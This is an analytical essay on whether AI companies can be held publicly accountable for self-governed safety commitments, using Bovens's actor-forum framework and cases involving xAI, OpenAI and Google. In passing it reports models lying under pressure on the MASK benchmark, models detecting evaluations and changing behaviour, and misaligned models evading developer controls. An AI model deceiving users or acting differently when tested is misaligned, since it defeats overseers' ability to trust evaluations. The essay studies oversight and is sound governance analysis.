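# Public accountability for AI companies' self-governed safety commitments: information, forum and consequences

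## What accountability is, and what AI companies have promised

The companies that build the most capable AI systems have publicly promised to test new models for dangerous abilities, to report what they find, and not to build or release a model whose risks they cannot control. Most of these commitments are self-governed, meaning that the company writes the promise, interprets it, checks whether it has kept it, and may amend it. Governments have helped arrange some of these commitments but have mostly left the interpreting and checking to the companies.

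If a company says that it kept such a promise, who can check, who can ask it to explain itself, and what happens if it did not? On 2 April 2025, shortly after Google released its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, a spokesperson for Google DeepMind, the division that develops Gemini, told Fortune (2025) that the model had gone through testing before release and that a report was coming. A week later Google had still not published a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limits and test results. Google may well have done the testing, but readers had only its word for that, and a magazine can ask for a report but has no power to require one.

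### Accountability as a relationship

Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, wanted to test the complaint that the European Union suffers from "accountability deficits". He found that people used "accountability" for almost anything good about a government, including openness, fairness, efficiency and integrity, which made the word too vague to establish whether there was a deficit. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) therefore narrowed the term to a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body to whom the actor must explain and justify what it did. The forum can question the actor and judge its conduct, and the actor may face consequences.

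The actor can be an individual or an organisation; here it is the AI company. The forum can be a minister, a journalist, a parliament, a court or an audit office, and need not be the actor's boss. Account-giving usually has three stages. First, the actor informs the forum about its conduct, including its reasons if something has gone wrong. The forum then questions the actor, and may challenge the information or the conduct itself. Finally, the forum passes judgement.

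Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens includes consequences because, without at least the possibility of them, he sees only a "non-committal provision of information". He does not require that anyone impose a penalty, and he avoids the word "sanction" because it sounds too legal. An ombudsman who cannot fine anybody may still get a wrong put right, and bad publicity can end a career. The consequences can also come from someone other than the forum. For example, an audit office exposes waste, and parliament then puts pressure on the minister.

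Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, takes the stricter view that there is no accountability without sanction, but also reports a narrower view on which the only sanctions that count are those for refusing to answer or answering badly. An AI company that would face consequences for silence, but not for a breach it frankly reported, is accountable on the narrower view but not on Bovens's, which requires that the forum's judgement of the breach itself could also have consequences for the company.

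Authors name the parts of the relationship differently. Three names will serve from here on.

| Condition | What it requires | In Bovens | In Kun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information condition | The forum can find out what the actor did, in enough detail to judge it | Informing | Requesting information |
| Forum condition | Some competent and independent body can require an explanation and judge it | Debating and judging | Discussion |
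| Consequences condition | Something that matters to the actor can follow from an adverse judgement | Possible consequences | Sanction |

The words "competent and independent" go beyond Bovens, who allows a superior inside the same organisation to be a forum. Without them, a company's own safety committee would satisfy the condition. *LAAF* (2026), a proposed accountability architecture for applications built on language models, divides the relationship into five elements. One of these, the standards against which the forum judges, has no row in the table. For a self-governed commitment, the standard is a text the company wrote, so an assessor has to examine that text before any of the three conditions.

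### What accountability is not

A company whose staff are conscientious, test carefully and worry about the right things is responsible in the sense of having a virtue. Bovens (2006), in *Analysing and Assessing Public Accountability*, a longer version of the same work, separates this virtue from accountability because people disagree about what responsible conduct is, whereas one can observe whether an actor has to answer to somebody. Good intentions may well make a company safer, but they do not give outsiders a way to find out whether the company has them, or what to do if it loses them.

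Accountability is more likely to be confused with transparency, since companies often offer published documents as evidence that they are accountable. Bovens treats openness as a prerequisite for accountability. An agency can put its annual report online, but nothing follows until a journalist, an interest group or, in his phrase, "a lonely Internet activist" notices something in it and gets a body such as a parliamentary committee to take it up. Similarly, a 200-page report on a new AI model may help to meet the information condition, but the other two conditions depend on who reads it and what they can do.

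Consultation also differs from accountability, which concerns what a company has already done. Experts invited to comment on a draft safety policy give the company advice about the future.

Accountability can still be voluntary. Bovens allows that the obligation to give account can be informal or even self-imposed, as when an organisation volunteers for an audit, and he calls account-giving without hierarchical power behind it "horizontal". He says the British Charter Mark, for which public bodies volunteered for an extensive assessment by independent assessors, comes close to this. A customer satisfaction survey does not, because the organisation owes nobody an explanation of the results. He counts a recurring evaluation with a fixed protocol as an accountability *arrangement*, but not an occasional one that an organisation sets up for itself. Many of the outside checks that AI companies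 have accepted fall somewhere between the two.

### What makes it public, and why a company would owe it

Accountability can be "public" in two senses. Citizens may be able to see the account, follow the questioning and learn the verdict, or the account may be about something of public concern. Steffek (2008) argues for a stricter sense, in which citizens scrutinize power through public debate. He complains that scholars have lost sight of this by stretching "public accountability" to cover answering to peers, markets, ombudsmen and courts. A company that briefs a government agency in confidence may be accountable to that agency, but it is not publicly accountable in Steffek's sense or in the sense of being open to citizens.

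It is less obvious that a private company owes the public this kind of accountability. Bovens's earlier chapter, *Public Accountability* (2005), covers officials who spend public money or exercise public authority, and largely leaves out purely private entities. The 2006 paper extends the idea to private bodies with public privileges or public funding, but an AI developer may have neither.

The better argument starts from who bears the risk. Citizens can call a minister to account because they delegated power to the government, but people can also have a claim simply because someone else's decisions affect them. Kun compares users of AI with the English barons of 1215, who had no adequate means of questioning or sanctioning a king whose decisions governed their lives. The barons used Magna Carta to create a committee of twenty-five to do it. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and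 colleagues, 2025) describes the risks of frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) as potentially systemic, affecting society on a massive scale, and argues that secrecy about testing and governance makes safety claims hard to verify. Those harmed could include people who, unlike customers and shareholders, never agreed to deal with the company, such as someone who falls ill in an epidemic that a model helped to start.

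When private activity puts strangers at risk, the usual remedy is a lawsuit afterwards, but lawsuits work badly where the harm could exceed what any company can pay or where nobody outside can trace the cause. The risk is a reason for somebody to be able to demand an account on behalf of those affected, though that could be a regulator working partly in confidence. It does not follow that the company must publish everything, and some test results would themselves help an attacker. Another, simpler ground for AI companies' duty to give an account is that the largest of them publicly accepted it.

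### The White House commitments, July 2023

On 21 July 2023 the White House secured voluntary commitments from seven companies, which the law firm Slaughter and May lists as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Nine more joined later. The text, which OpenAI also posted, has eight items. The companies undertook:

1. to have people inside and outside the company attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour ("red-teaming");
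2. to work toward sharing information about risks with each other and with governments;
3. to protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, from theft;
4. to reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. to develop ways of marking AI-generated sound and images;
6. to report publicly on what their models can do, where they fail and how they should be used;
7. to prioritise research on societal risks;
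8. to build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

The sixth item matters most for accountability. It calls for reports on "all new significant model public releases within scope", and each report should include the safety evaluations, significant limitations and results of adversarial testing. The scope clause narrows this considerably, because where the commitments mention particular models, they apply only to generative models more powerful overall than the frontier of the time, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. The companies intended the promises to last until regulation covering substantially the same issues came into force. The text does not appoint anyone to check compliance. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) later scored the sixteen signatories and found an average of 64% for public reporting.

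### The Seoul commitments, May 2024

Ten months later, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) listed sixteen signatories: the seven companies that had been first to make commitments at the White House, and Cohere, IBM, xAI, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, G42, Zhipu.ai and the Technology Innovation Institute. In the same announcement, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the agreement and said that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany it.

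The full text of the commitments, archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), goes further than the 2023 list. Each company promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The company would assess its models' risks, set thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, and explain how it would keep risks below them. In the extreme, if it could not do so, it would not "develop or deploy a model or system at all".

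Three paragraphs deal with accountability and openness. Paragraph VI, under the heading that organisations "are accountable" for developing and deploying their models safely, commits them to keep the earlier promises, including by reviewing "internal accountability and governance frameworks" and assigning roles and resources. All of this happens inside the company, so in the terms above, the paragraph describes an actor organising itself, with no forum.

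In paragraph VII, the companies promise to be publicly transparent about how they are carrying out these commitments, except where publishing information would increase risk, or would divulge sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Both reasons for withholding information can be legitimate. But the text names no one to judge whether they apply, so each company decides for itself, and outsiders who have not seen the withheld material cannot easily dispute the decision. The signatories should still share more detail with "trusted actors", including their home governments, "as appropriate". That could support accountability to a government, but it is not enough for accountability to the public.

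Under Paragraph VIII, each company is to explain "how, if at all" governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing its risks, its framework and its adherence to that framework. Because of the words "if at all", a company that involves none of them can keep this promise by saying so.

### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a company's published policy for managing severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, before the Seoul commitments. OpenAI's equivalent is the Preparedness Framework. By December 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had counted twelve companies with such a policy, including ten of the sixteen that originally signed the Seoul commitments.

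Most frameworks are built from conditional rules. The company begins with a threat model, a plausible path from an AI system to a catastrophe, such as someone with little training using it to make a biological weapon. It uses this to set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. It then runs evaluations to see whether a model is approaching that level. If the model reaches it, the company must have matching protections in place against both theft of the weights and misuse by people with access. If the protections are not ready, the company delays release or, under some frameworks, halts development. The second version of OpenAI's framework, for example, had two levels. A model with "High" capability needed sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one with "Critical" capability needed them during development.

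METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies, conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. All twelve addressed accountability, but METR's category covers *intentions* to set up internal and external oversight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes differences that these counts don't capture: how the policies define thresholds, how often they require evaluations, how much margin they leave before a threshold, and whether the last resort is pausing development or deleting the model's weights.

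These policies also change quickly. METR's comparison used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, but METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic reached version 3.4 in 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026 after its Astra model came near a critical threshold for cyberattack ability. Anyone assessing a company's conduct therefore needs the version in force at the time.

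Companies and outsiders may want different things from these documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) distinguishes between using a framework to guide the company's own learning, which benefits from flexibility, and using it as a public statement that others can hold the company to. A vague, often revised policy might work well for learning but be nearly useless for holding the company to account. Recent laws in California and the EU rely on frameworks as public statements, as would any public judgement of the voluntary accord that companies signed with the White House in September 2026.

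### The order of an assessment

An assessor first identifies the promise, then establishes the facts, then looks for a forum and finally for consequences. In the Gemini case, the promise was Google's 2023 commitment to publish a report on each significant new model within scope. It sets no deadline, so Google could say the report was late only by its critics' standards. On 9 April, the known facts were that a spokesperson had said testing had taken place and that there was no model card. The body asking questions was a magazine, which could publish Google's answer but could not demand a better one. The commitments provide for no consequences, which left only the damage an unfavourable article could do.

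## What each of the three conditions requires

Companies rarely fail a condition outright. In the Gemini case, Google gave Fortune some information, Fortune asked questions, and an unfavourable article was a consequence of sorts. To judge whether that was enough, an assessor has to break each condition into narrower questions. A "yes" to any of the questions below counts in favour of accountability.

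| Condition | Test | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Complete | Does the account cover everything the promise covers, including bad results? |
| | Timely | Does it arrive while a judgement could still make a difference? |
| | Checkable | Can someone other than the company confirm it from the underlying evidence? |
| | Open to the forum | Does the body that judges receive it, including what the public doesn't see? |
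| Forum | Right to ask | Must the company answer this body's questions? |
| | Competence | Does the body have the expertise, staff and time to understand the answers? |
| | Independence | Can it reach an unwelcome verdict without risking its own money, access or position? |
| | Duty to judge | Must it reach a verdict once it has the facts? |
| Consequences | Likely | Would something probably follow from an adverse verdict? |
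| | Large enough | Would it outweigh what the company gained by breaking the promise? |
| | Outside the company's control | Is the company unable to prevent or reverse it? |

Most of these tests have precedents in research on public bodies. Bovens (2010), in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, asks whether the forum received sufficient and timely information, is independent enough of the actor, and has serious powers to investigate and sanction. The case for checkability comes from Lindberg (2009), who considers in *Accountability* networks where a powerful patron does favours for clients. A client may be able to ask what the patron has done for everyone else but usually has few means of verifying the answer, so Lindberg rates accountability there as low. Someone who reads a company's statement that its model lacked the dangerous abilities it was tested for is in much the same position as the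 client, unless an outsider has seen the results.

The duty to judge goes further than Bovens's definition, which requires only that a forum *can* pass judgement. *Does Public Accountability Work?* (Bovens, Schillemans and 't Hart, 2008) shows why the duty is worth adding. It examines the boards that oversee eight Dutch executive agencies. The boards could demand access to an agency's records and buildings, and some could question employees in closed meetings, but they hardly ever used these powers. In 2004 the press and parliament attacked the social security agency UWV over the cost of its new head office. UWV's board had approved general guidelines for the move but failed to monitor how the managers carried them out. The agency's director had to leave, and the minister asked the board in a public letter why it had not prevented the spending. A board like this has the right to ask questions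 and probably the competence to judge the answers, but it still misses problems it was set up to catch.

Adding up the answers into a score would be a mistake. Lindberg (2013), in *Mapping accountability*, warns against definitions that let strength on one attribute compensate for the absence of another, because if one attribute can be missing, there is no clear reason why two or three can't be. A company that publishes excellent reports but answers to no forum still fails the forum condition.

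### Whether embarrassment is enough

Bad publicity is the most obvious penalty for breaking a promise that no law enforces. Bovens accepts it as a possible consequence, and even counts having to give account in front of television cameras as one.

Lindberg treats accountability as one of several ways of limiting power, and lists public shame and economic pressure as separate ways, alongside violence and anarchy. On this view, a company that keeps its promises because it fears bad publicity is constrained, but nobody is holding it to account.

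This is part of a wider dispute. Lindberg accuses the "Utrecht School", meaning Bovens and the researchers who use his definition, of reinventing an existing concept. In the classic account, a principal who gives an agent the power to make decisions must be able to make the agent answer for them. Lindberg thinks the terms "actor" and "forum" add nothing to this. Worse, in his view, they blur the difference between accountability and other constraints on power. He also says the school misreads "sanction" as meaning only punishment.

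The complaint about "sanction" matters little, since both sides allow for rewards. The charge of reinvention is weaker for AI companies than for governments. In Lindberg's sequence, accountability begins when the principal transfers power to the agent, but AI companies acquired the power to decide how much risk is acceptable by building the models, without the public handing it to them. The term "forum" can include a court or regulator that never delegated anything to the company. But the complaint about blurring seems right for a practical reason. Every company has a reputation, so if any threat to reputation counted as accountability, no company could lack it.

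Lindberg's own fairly modest minimum requires an agent, a domain in which it has discretion, a principal, a right for the principal to demand explanations, and a right to punish the agent for failing to give them. He does not require a right to punish the agent for the decision itself, so his view is close to the narrower one that Kun reports. Like Bovens, Lindberg uses the ombudsman as an example, but he points out that an ombudsman who cannot get an answer can turn to the courts. A magazine usually cannot do this when a company ignores its questions.

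Embarrassment can reasonably count as a consequence, but it should be held to the same tests as a fine. It does well on control, because a company cannot call off a hostile press. It does less well on likelihood, because press coverage depends on what else is in the news. It may also fall on the wrong company, since a company that publishes a poor test result gives critics more to write about than one that publishes nothing. Its size depends on whether the company's customers, staff and investors care.

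### Disclosure to everyone and to no one in particular

Companies often address their safety reports to the public. Bovens accepts that the general public can be a forum, though a "virtual" one. He uses the term "social accountability" for direct relations between an organisation and its clients, citizens or civil society, through public reports, citizen panels and external reviews. For Bovens, the actor must be, or *feel*, obliged to inform the forum, so a company that feels it owes the public a report could meet this requirement.

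A company can stop feeling obliged to account for itself. Lindberg objects to definitions of social accountability that leave out any right to sanction, because decision-makers then hold themselves to account only as far as they like. The general public also cannot collectively question the company or decide whether its answer was good enough. For the forum condition, an assessor should therefore look for an identifiable body that can act on the public's behalf.

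Fox (2007), in *The uncertain relationship between transparency and accountability*, questions the common assumption that transparency generates accountability. He argues that transparency works through shame, that the shameless may not mind exposure, and that revealing the truth often does not lead to justice. He therefore distinguishes "clear" transparency, which reveals how an institution really behaves, from "opaque" transparency, which does not. He also distinguishes "soft" accountability, which stops at getting answers, from "hard" accountability, which includes the possibility of sanctions.

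Suppose a company publishes a report admitting that it released a model before finishing a test it had promised to run. This is clear transparency. If a reader complains and the company chooses to reply, there is also some soft accountability, though the company could have ignored the complaint. If the same report goes to a regulator that can demand an explanation and order the model's withdrawal, there is hard accountability, even though the company has disclosed nothing more. But if the report had left out the unfinished test, even the regulator might have had no reason to act.

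### Whether several weak forums can do the work of a strong one

Few of the bodies that watch AI companies would pass every test in the table on their own. Willems and Van Dooren (2012), in *Coming to Terms with Accountability*, are more optimistic than most about such cases. They argue that when many forums are considered together, no function of accountability has to depend on a single forum working well, and each forum can serve several functions.

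*An Interactionist View of Accountability* describes how the media can act rather like prosecutors. They are well informed but have no formal power to sanction anyone, so they try to provoke a reaction from a forum that has it, such as voters, who can remove a politician but may be poorly informed. Bovens and colleagues report something similar with the Dutch agencies, where ministries treated the boards as a fire alarm. A civil servant said they would take a negative statement from a board very seriously, because the agency would have done everything to prevent it.

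For example, a researcher at a non-profit might notice that a promised test is missing from an AI company's report, a journalist might get the company to confirm it, and a state attorney general might then open an investigation. Each forum supplies something the others lack. But ten newspapers that all rely on the same company report are no better able to check it than one. An assessor can apply the table to the whole group of forums by asking which member passes each test. If no member can see the underlying evidence, the group fails on checkability, however large it is. The members also have to notice each other's signals, and *An Interactionist View of Accountability* cautions that forums do not necessarily coordinate.

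More forums can also make things worse. Bovens and colleagues call this accountability "overload". Its signs are heavy demands on time, contradictory criteria, standards far beyond normal good practice, and standards that encourage people to game them. *Dissecting multiple accountabilities* (Aleksovska and Schillemans, 2022) argues that the main difficulty is conflicting demands, which can come from a single forum as well as from several. Some scholars also describe an accountability trap, in which officials under constant scrutiny get better at satisfying their forums but not at their jobs. If many outsiders judge an AI company by its documents, the company may mostly improve the documents rather than its safety practices.

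### Good conduct and good arrangements

A company might reply that its record matters more than the mechanisms for holding it accountable. The political scientists Carl Friedrich and Herman Finer had a similar dispute around 1940 over what keeps civil servants responsible. Friedrich relied largely on civil servants' own sense of responsibility and their loyalty to professional standards, while Finer wanted a system for correcting and punishing them, up to dismissal.

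Bovens thinks both had a point. Friedrich was writing about accountability as a virtue of the people who act, and Finer about accountability as an external mechanism for judging them. The two support each other, because a forum needs standards of good conduct to judge by, and those standards have little effect if nobody can enforce them. But either can exist without the other.

Scorecards of AI companies can confuse conduct with accountability. The study that scored the White House signatories on public reporting measured conduct. A company could score 100% on such a measure and still answer to nobody, while a company under a strict regulator could score badly because the regulator had exposed its failings. The questions in the table concern the arrangement for holding a company to account, so they can't show that the company is reckless, and a good safety record doesn't answer them.

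### What accountability is supposed to achieve

An arrangement can meet all three conditions and still be of little use for a particular purpose. Bovens and colleagues built an assessment tool around three purposes that recur in the literature:

- **Democratic control.** Do elected representatives, or bodies acting for them, learn what the actor did, and can they get it to change course?
- **Prevention of abuse.** Does the forum have the investigative powers to uncover misconduct, and sanctions credible enough to deter it? The paper calls this the constitutional perspective.
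- **Learning.** Does the actor get accurate feedback and discuss it with people who matter, in a setting safe enough that it doesn't become defensive?

An assessor using the tool examines information, debate and consequences separately for each purpose. The researchers applied it to the Dutch boards, using interviews with around 40 people, and found that the boards did well only on learning. Managers described them as sparring partners who asked difficult questions about new policies, usually early enough to influence the decision. But when an agency clashed with its minister, the boards tended to side with the agency, and one member said, "I'm not here to help the minister". The boards also paid little attention to possible abuses.

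These purposes can conflict. Heavy sanctions deter abuse, but they also give people a reason to hide mistakes, which hinders learning. The tool does not produce an overall grade because the weight of each purpose depends on the assessor's values. For AI safety promises, learning matters a lot because methods for testing models are still immature. But a promise not to release a dangerous model matters most when the company has a strong commercial reason to release it. Accountability then has to prevent abuse, and a friendly adviser who improves the company's tests may be little help with that.

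### Rost's comparison of six arrangements

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, used Bovens's conditions to compare six governance arrangements. Five of them govern AI. The sixth is the international system of nuclear safeguards, which people often propose as a model for AI. Rost asked six questions about each arrangement. Besides accountability, they covered:

- legitimacy, or whether the arrangement justifies its decisions in terms that people subject to them could accept;
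- corrigibility, or whether outsiders can correct or halt the AI system;
- non-domination, or whether affected people can contest decisions;
- subsidiarity, or whether authority sits at the right level;
- resilience, or whether the arrangement holds up under stress.

An accountability arrangement was "strong" if information, debate and judgement all operated, with an independent forum and demonstrated enforcement. It was "adequate" if all the conditions were present with limited gaps, "strained" if at least one was substantially impaired (for example, because information depended on self-reports), and "failing" if at least one was absent.

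| Arrangement | Accountability | Rost's main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Sentencing algorithms in US courts | Strained | Trade secrets block information, and developers face no structured forum |
| US regulation of AI medical devices | Strong | The regulator reviews evidence before sale and can recall products |
| EU AI Act | Strained | Providers largely assess themselves, and many national authorities were not in place |
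| Nuclear safeguards | Strong | Inspectors take physical measurements, and the UN Security Council can impose sanctions |
| UK AI Security Institute | Adequate | It publishes evaluations and faces parliamentary scrutiny, but depends on companies' cooperation |
| Voluntary commitments by AI companies | Failing | Companies report on themselves, and no outside body can demand answers or impose consequences |

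The medical-device rating has the most detailed explanation. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews devices before they reach the market, publishes summaries of its decisions and keeps a database of adverse events. Manufacturers have to report to the agency, which can order label changes, recall devices, withdraw authorisation and impose civil penalties. Rost concedes that the system relies more on manufacturers' own reports once a device is on sale, and that another analyst might therefore have chosen "adequate".

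Rost concludes that none of Bovens's conditions functions for the voluntary commitments. In 2024, OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems, and senior safety researchers left, but no accountability mechanism was triggered. Bovens counts bad publicity as a consequence, so Rost's conclusion is too strong on that condition. The rating still holds, because one absent condition is enough on Rost's scale, and no independent forum could require the companies to justify themselves. The paper dates from April 2026, so it does not cover the accord that companies signed that September.

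Two of the higher ratings deserve some caution. The UK institute's "adequate" seems to rest largely on how well the institute itself answers to Parliament and the public. Accountability is much weaker if the actor is the AI company, since the institute, by Rost's account, cannot compel disclosure or block a release. The nuclear safeguards regime is rated "strong" but does not do well on the tests of timeliness and likelihood, because the June 2025 resolution that found Iran in breach came years after the violations, and permanent members of the Security Council can veto action against their allies.

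Rost also explains why more disclosure may not fix self-governance. COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates whether defendants will reoffend, is a fairly simple statistical model. Its maker keeps the method secret, but a trained reviewer with access could assess it, so a legal duty to disclose would largely solve the problem. With voluntary commitments, the company designs the standard, runs the tests and interprets the results. Rost calls this "self-referential opacity" because there is no overseer outside the company. The tests can also be unreliable, because some models detect that they are being evaluated, with accuracy approaching 80% in work that Rost cites, and adjust their behaviour. A company could therefore report its tests completely and honestly and still be wrong about the model.

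The ratings are the judgements of one person, Rost, who devised the framework and runs an organisation that studies AI governance. Rost presents the patterns as hypotheses for other raters to test. The larger problem is that the arrangement with the weakest design also covers the most capable models, so six cases cannot separate the effect of weak institutions from the effect of models that are hard to oversee. The arrangements also differ in age. Voluntary commitments were strained or failing on all six questions and medical device regulation on only one, but the commitments date only from 2023, while the FDA has been regulating since 1906. The "failing" rating for accountability still stands, because it rests on the lack of a forum and consequences, whatever the reason for that lack. But it is harder to predict how much a regulator with the FDA's powers would achieve if it had to judge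 frontier AI models.

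## Whether a promise is specific enough to be broken

Google's 2023 promise set no deadline, so nobody could show that its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro was late. Before asking whether a company kept a promise, an assessor should check that some conduct would clearly break it. The assessor can do this by rewriting the promise in six parts and seeing which ones the company left out.

| Part | Question | What the company can say if the part is missing |
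|---|---|---|
| Who | Which company, team or officer has the duty? | It was somebody else's job |
| What | What must they do or avoid doing? | Whatever we did was enough |
| When | By what date, or before what event? | We haven't got to it yet |
| Trigger | What brings the duty into force? | The duty never arose |
| Measure | Which test or fact settles whether the trigger occurred and the duty was met? | Our evidence shows that we complied |
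| Decider | Who resolves doubts about the other five? | We have considered the matter and found no breach |

Whether a promise is specific enough to be broken is a narrower question than whether a safety framework is good. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in other high-risk industries. A rule could do badly on criteria like these and still be specific enough for a breach to be identified.

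### xAI's honesty limit

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, published its Risk Management Framework on 20 August 2025. To guard against losing control of a model, xAI (2025) made it a condition of deployment that the model have "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". MASK is a public test that puts a question to a model twice, once neutrally and once under pressure to lie. In one item, the model plays a marketing assistant at San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. If the model says yes to the tourist but no to the neutral question, the answer counts as a lie.

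Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) gave a dishonesty rate of 71.9% for a new coding model. xAI released the model anyway. It said it had built the model for coding and did not expect wide use as a general assistant, so the results "do not currently pose serious concerns".

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the watchdog AI Lab Watch, objected in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (2025) that the limit did not depend on a model's capabilities or use. The Information also concluded that xAI had violated its policy, in a story published the week California's governor signed SB 53, which requires the largest AI companies to follow their own safety frameworks. xAI's documents support the critics. The rule has no exception for coding models, and xAI wrote in the model card that it ran most of the usual tests because people could use this one for general chat.

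xAI had a better defence that it did not use. It had described the framework's thresholds as ones it "may utilize", and had added at the end that the benefits of a particular type of release might outweigh the risks that one benchmark identified. A coding model could be such a release, but the model card doesn't weigh any benefits against the MASK result. xAI therefore broke the rule as written, although the rest of the framework leaves room for argument. Since the framework names no outside decider, nobody could reject xAI's excuse.

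xAI (2025) kept the limit in the December version of its framework, which it wrote to comply with SB 53. In April 2026, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reported a rate of 27% on a modified version of MASK. It gave no score for the mode in which several agents work together, because the test interferes with the agents' instructions. By June, xAI (2026) had dropped the limit. It now promises to go ahead only if a model's risks "are determined to be acceptable", with no number and no outsider involved in the determination. A model that scored 71.9% would not clearly break this promise.

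### OpenAI's safeguards against misalignment

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a table that lists the risk and the required safeguards for each capability threshold in separate columns. For "large-scale internal deployment" of a model with High capability in cybersecurity, the safeguards column requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" (a model's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend). The risk column describes how such a model might get around OpenAI's technical controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy (the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as an entire cyberattack, without human direction), but the safeguards column does not mention autonomy.

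On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a group that tracks companies' safety policies, alleged that OpenAI had not put in place the misalignment safeguards its safety framework required, and had therefore violated California's SB 53, which took effect that January (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, which it said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and said future versions would make the intended meaning more explicit.

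Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. Ten months before the dispute, Stein-Perlman had interpreted it as the critics did in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), though he added "probably". The framework also lists a model's lack of autonomous capability among the arguments OpenAI could use to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are sufficient. This suggests that OpenAI should have made that argument in a Safeguards Report, which assesses safeguards and the remaining risk, rather than using it as a reason not to write one.

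OpenAI's reading also has some support. A separate table lists a misalignment report as a possible response to long-range autonomy in any model with a High capability. For cybersecurity, that entry would be redundant if High capability alone were enough to require the report. The critics still have the better reading, because the column that sets the requirement does not make long-range autonomy a condition. On their reading, OpenAI very probably broke its promise, since it acknowledged in the system card that its monitoring of internal use would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report.

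Even on OpenAI's reading, an outsider could not establish that the company complied. OpenAI had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes and the judgement of its own experts. The system card also describes tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which found that the model was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. Such progress falls short of planning and executing an attack without human direction, but it makes the model's lack of autonomy less certain.

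OpenAI also handled its two uncertainties in opposite ways, treating the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, but as lacking long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of it.

The complaint had produced no public verdict when Nolan reported it on 10 February. California's Attorney General, who can enforce SB 53, would not confirm or deny an investigation. Anyone making a later complaint might first have to establish which document contains the promise, because in May OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the law, and said that the Preparedness Framework included practices that went beyond legal requirements.

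The same gap appeared at a higher level in August, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its Astra model. Under its framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. It paused only the internal activities that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements. The framework does not settle whether "cannot rule out" counts as reaching the threshold, or whether the stricter requirements were the safeguards it had left unspecified, so it is unclear whether this pause was enough.

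### Google's "meaningful new capabilities"

In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article about The Midas Project's findings, Gallagher quotes a promise in Google's Frontier Safety Framework to run evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google updated Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini model spends longer reasoning before it answers. The updated version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

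Midas asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think was running on Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's evaluations applied. After a further question, the spokesperson added that Google's additional safety evaluations had confirmed that the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher takes this as a sign that Deep Think had already been running on the newer model, and that users had therefore had it for seven days before Google announced it.

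That may be right, but the timing does not prove it, and longer reasoning can raise a score without any change to the underlying model. Still, the promise depends on capabilities and performance, regardless of the underlying model, and a score that more than doubles is hard to call immaterial. Because the clause does not specify which capabilities are "meaningful", Google could still reply that skill at abstract puzzles is weak evidence of whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

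Google's second answer is the stronger defence. Gallagher describes a duty to evaluate the model, but Midas had asked about publication. If Google ran suitable tests before the update, it kept that promise, though nobody outside the company could tell whether it had. The evidence for a breach is therefore weaker than in the xAI and OpenAI cases.

### When vague wording is justified

Companies have reasons for avoiding precise rules. METR notes that there is no consensus on what level of risk is acceptable. Microsoft has defended qualitative thresholds by arguing that people are still learning how to assess these risks, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) says to expect significant revisions. If outsiders treated every early commitment as final, a cautious company might promise very little.

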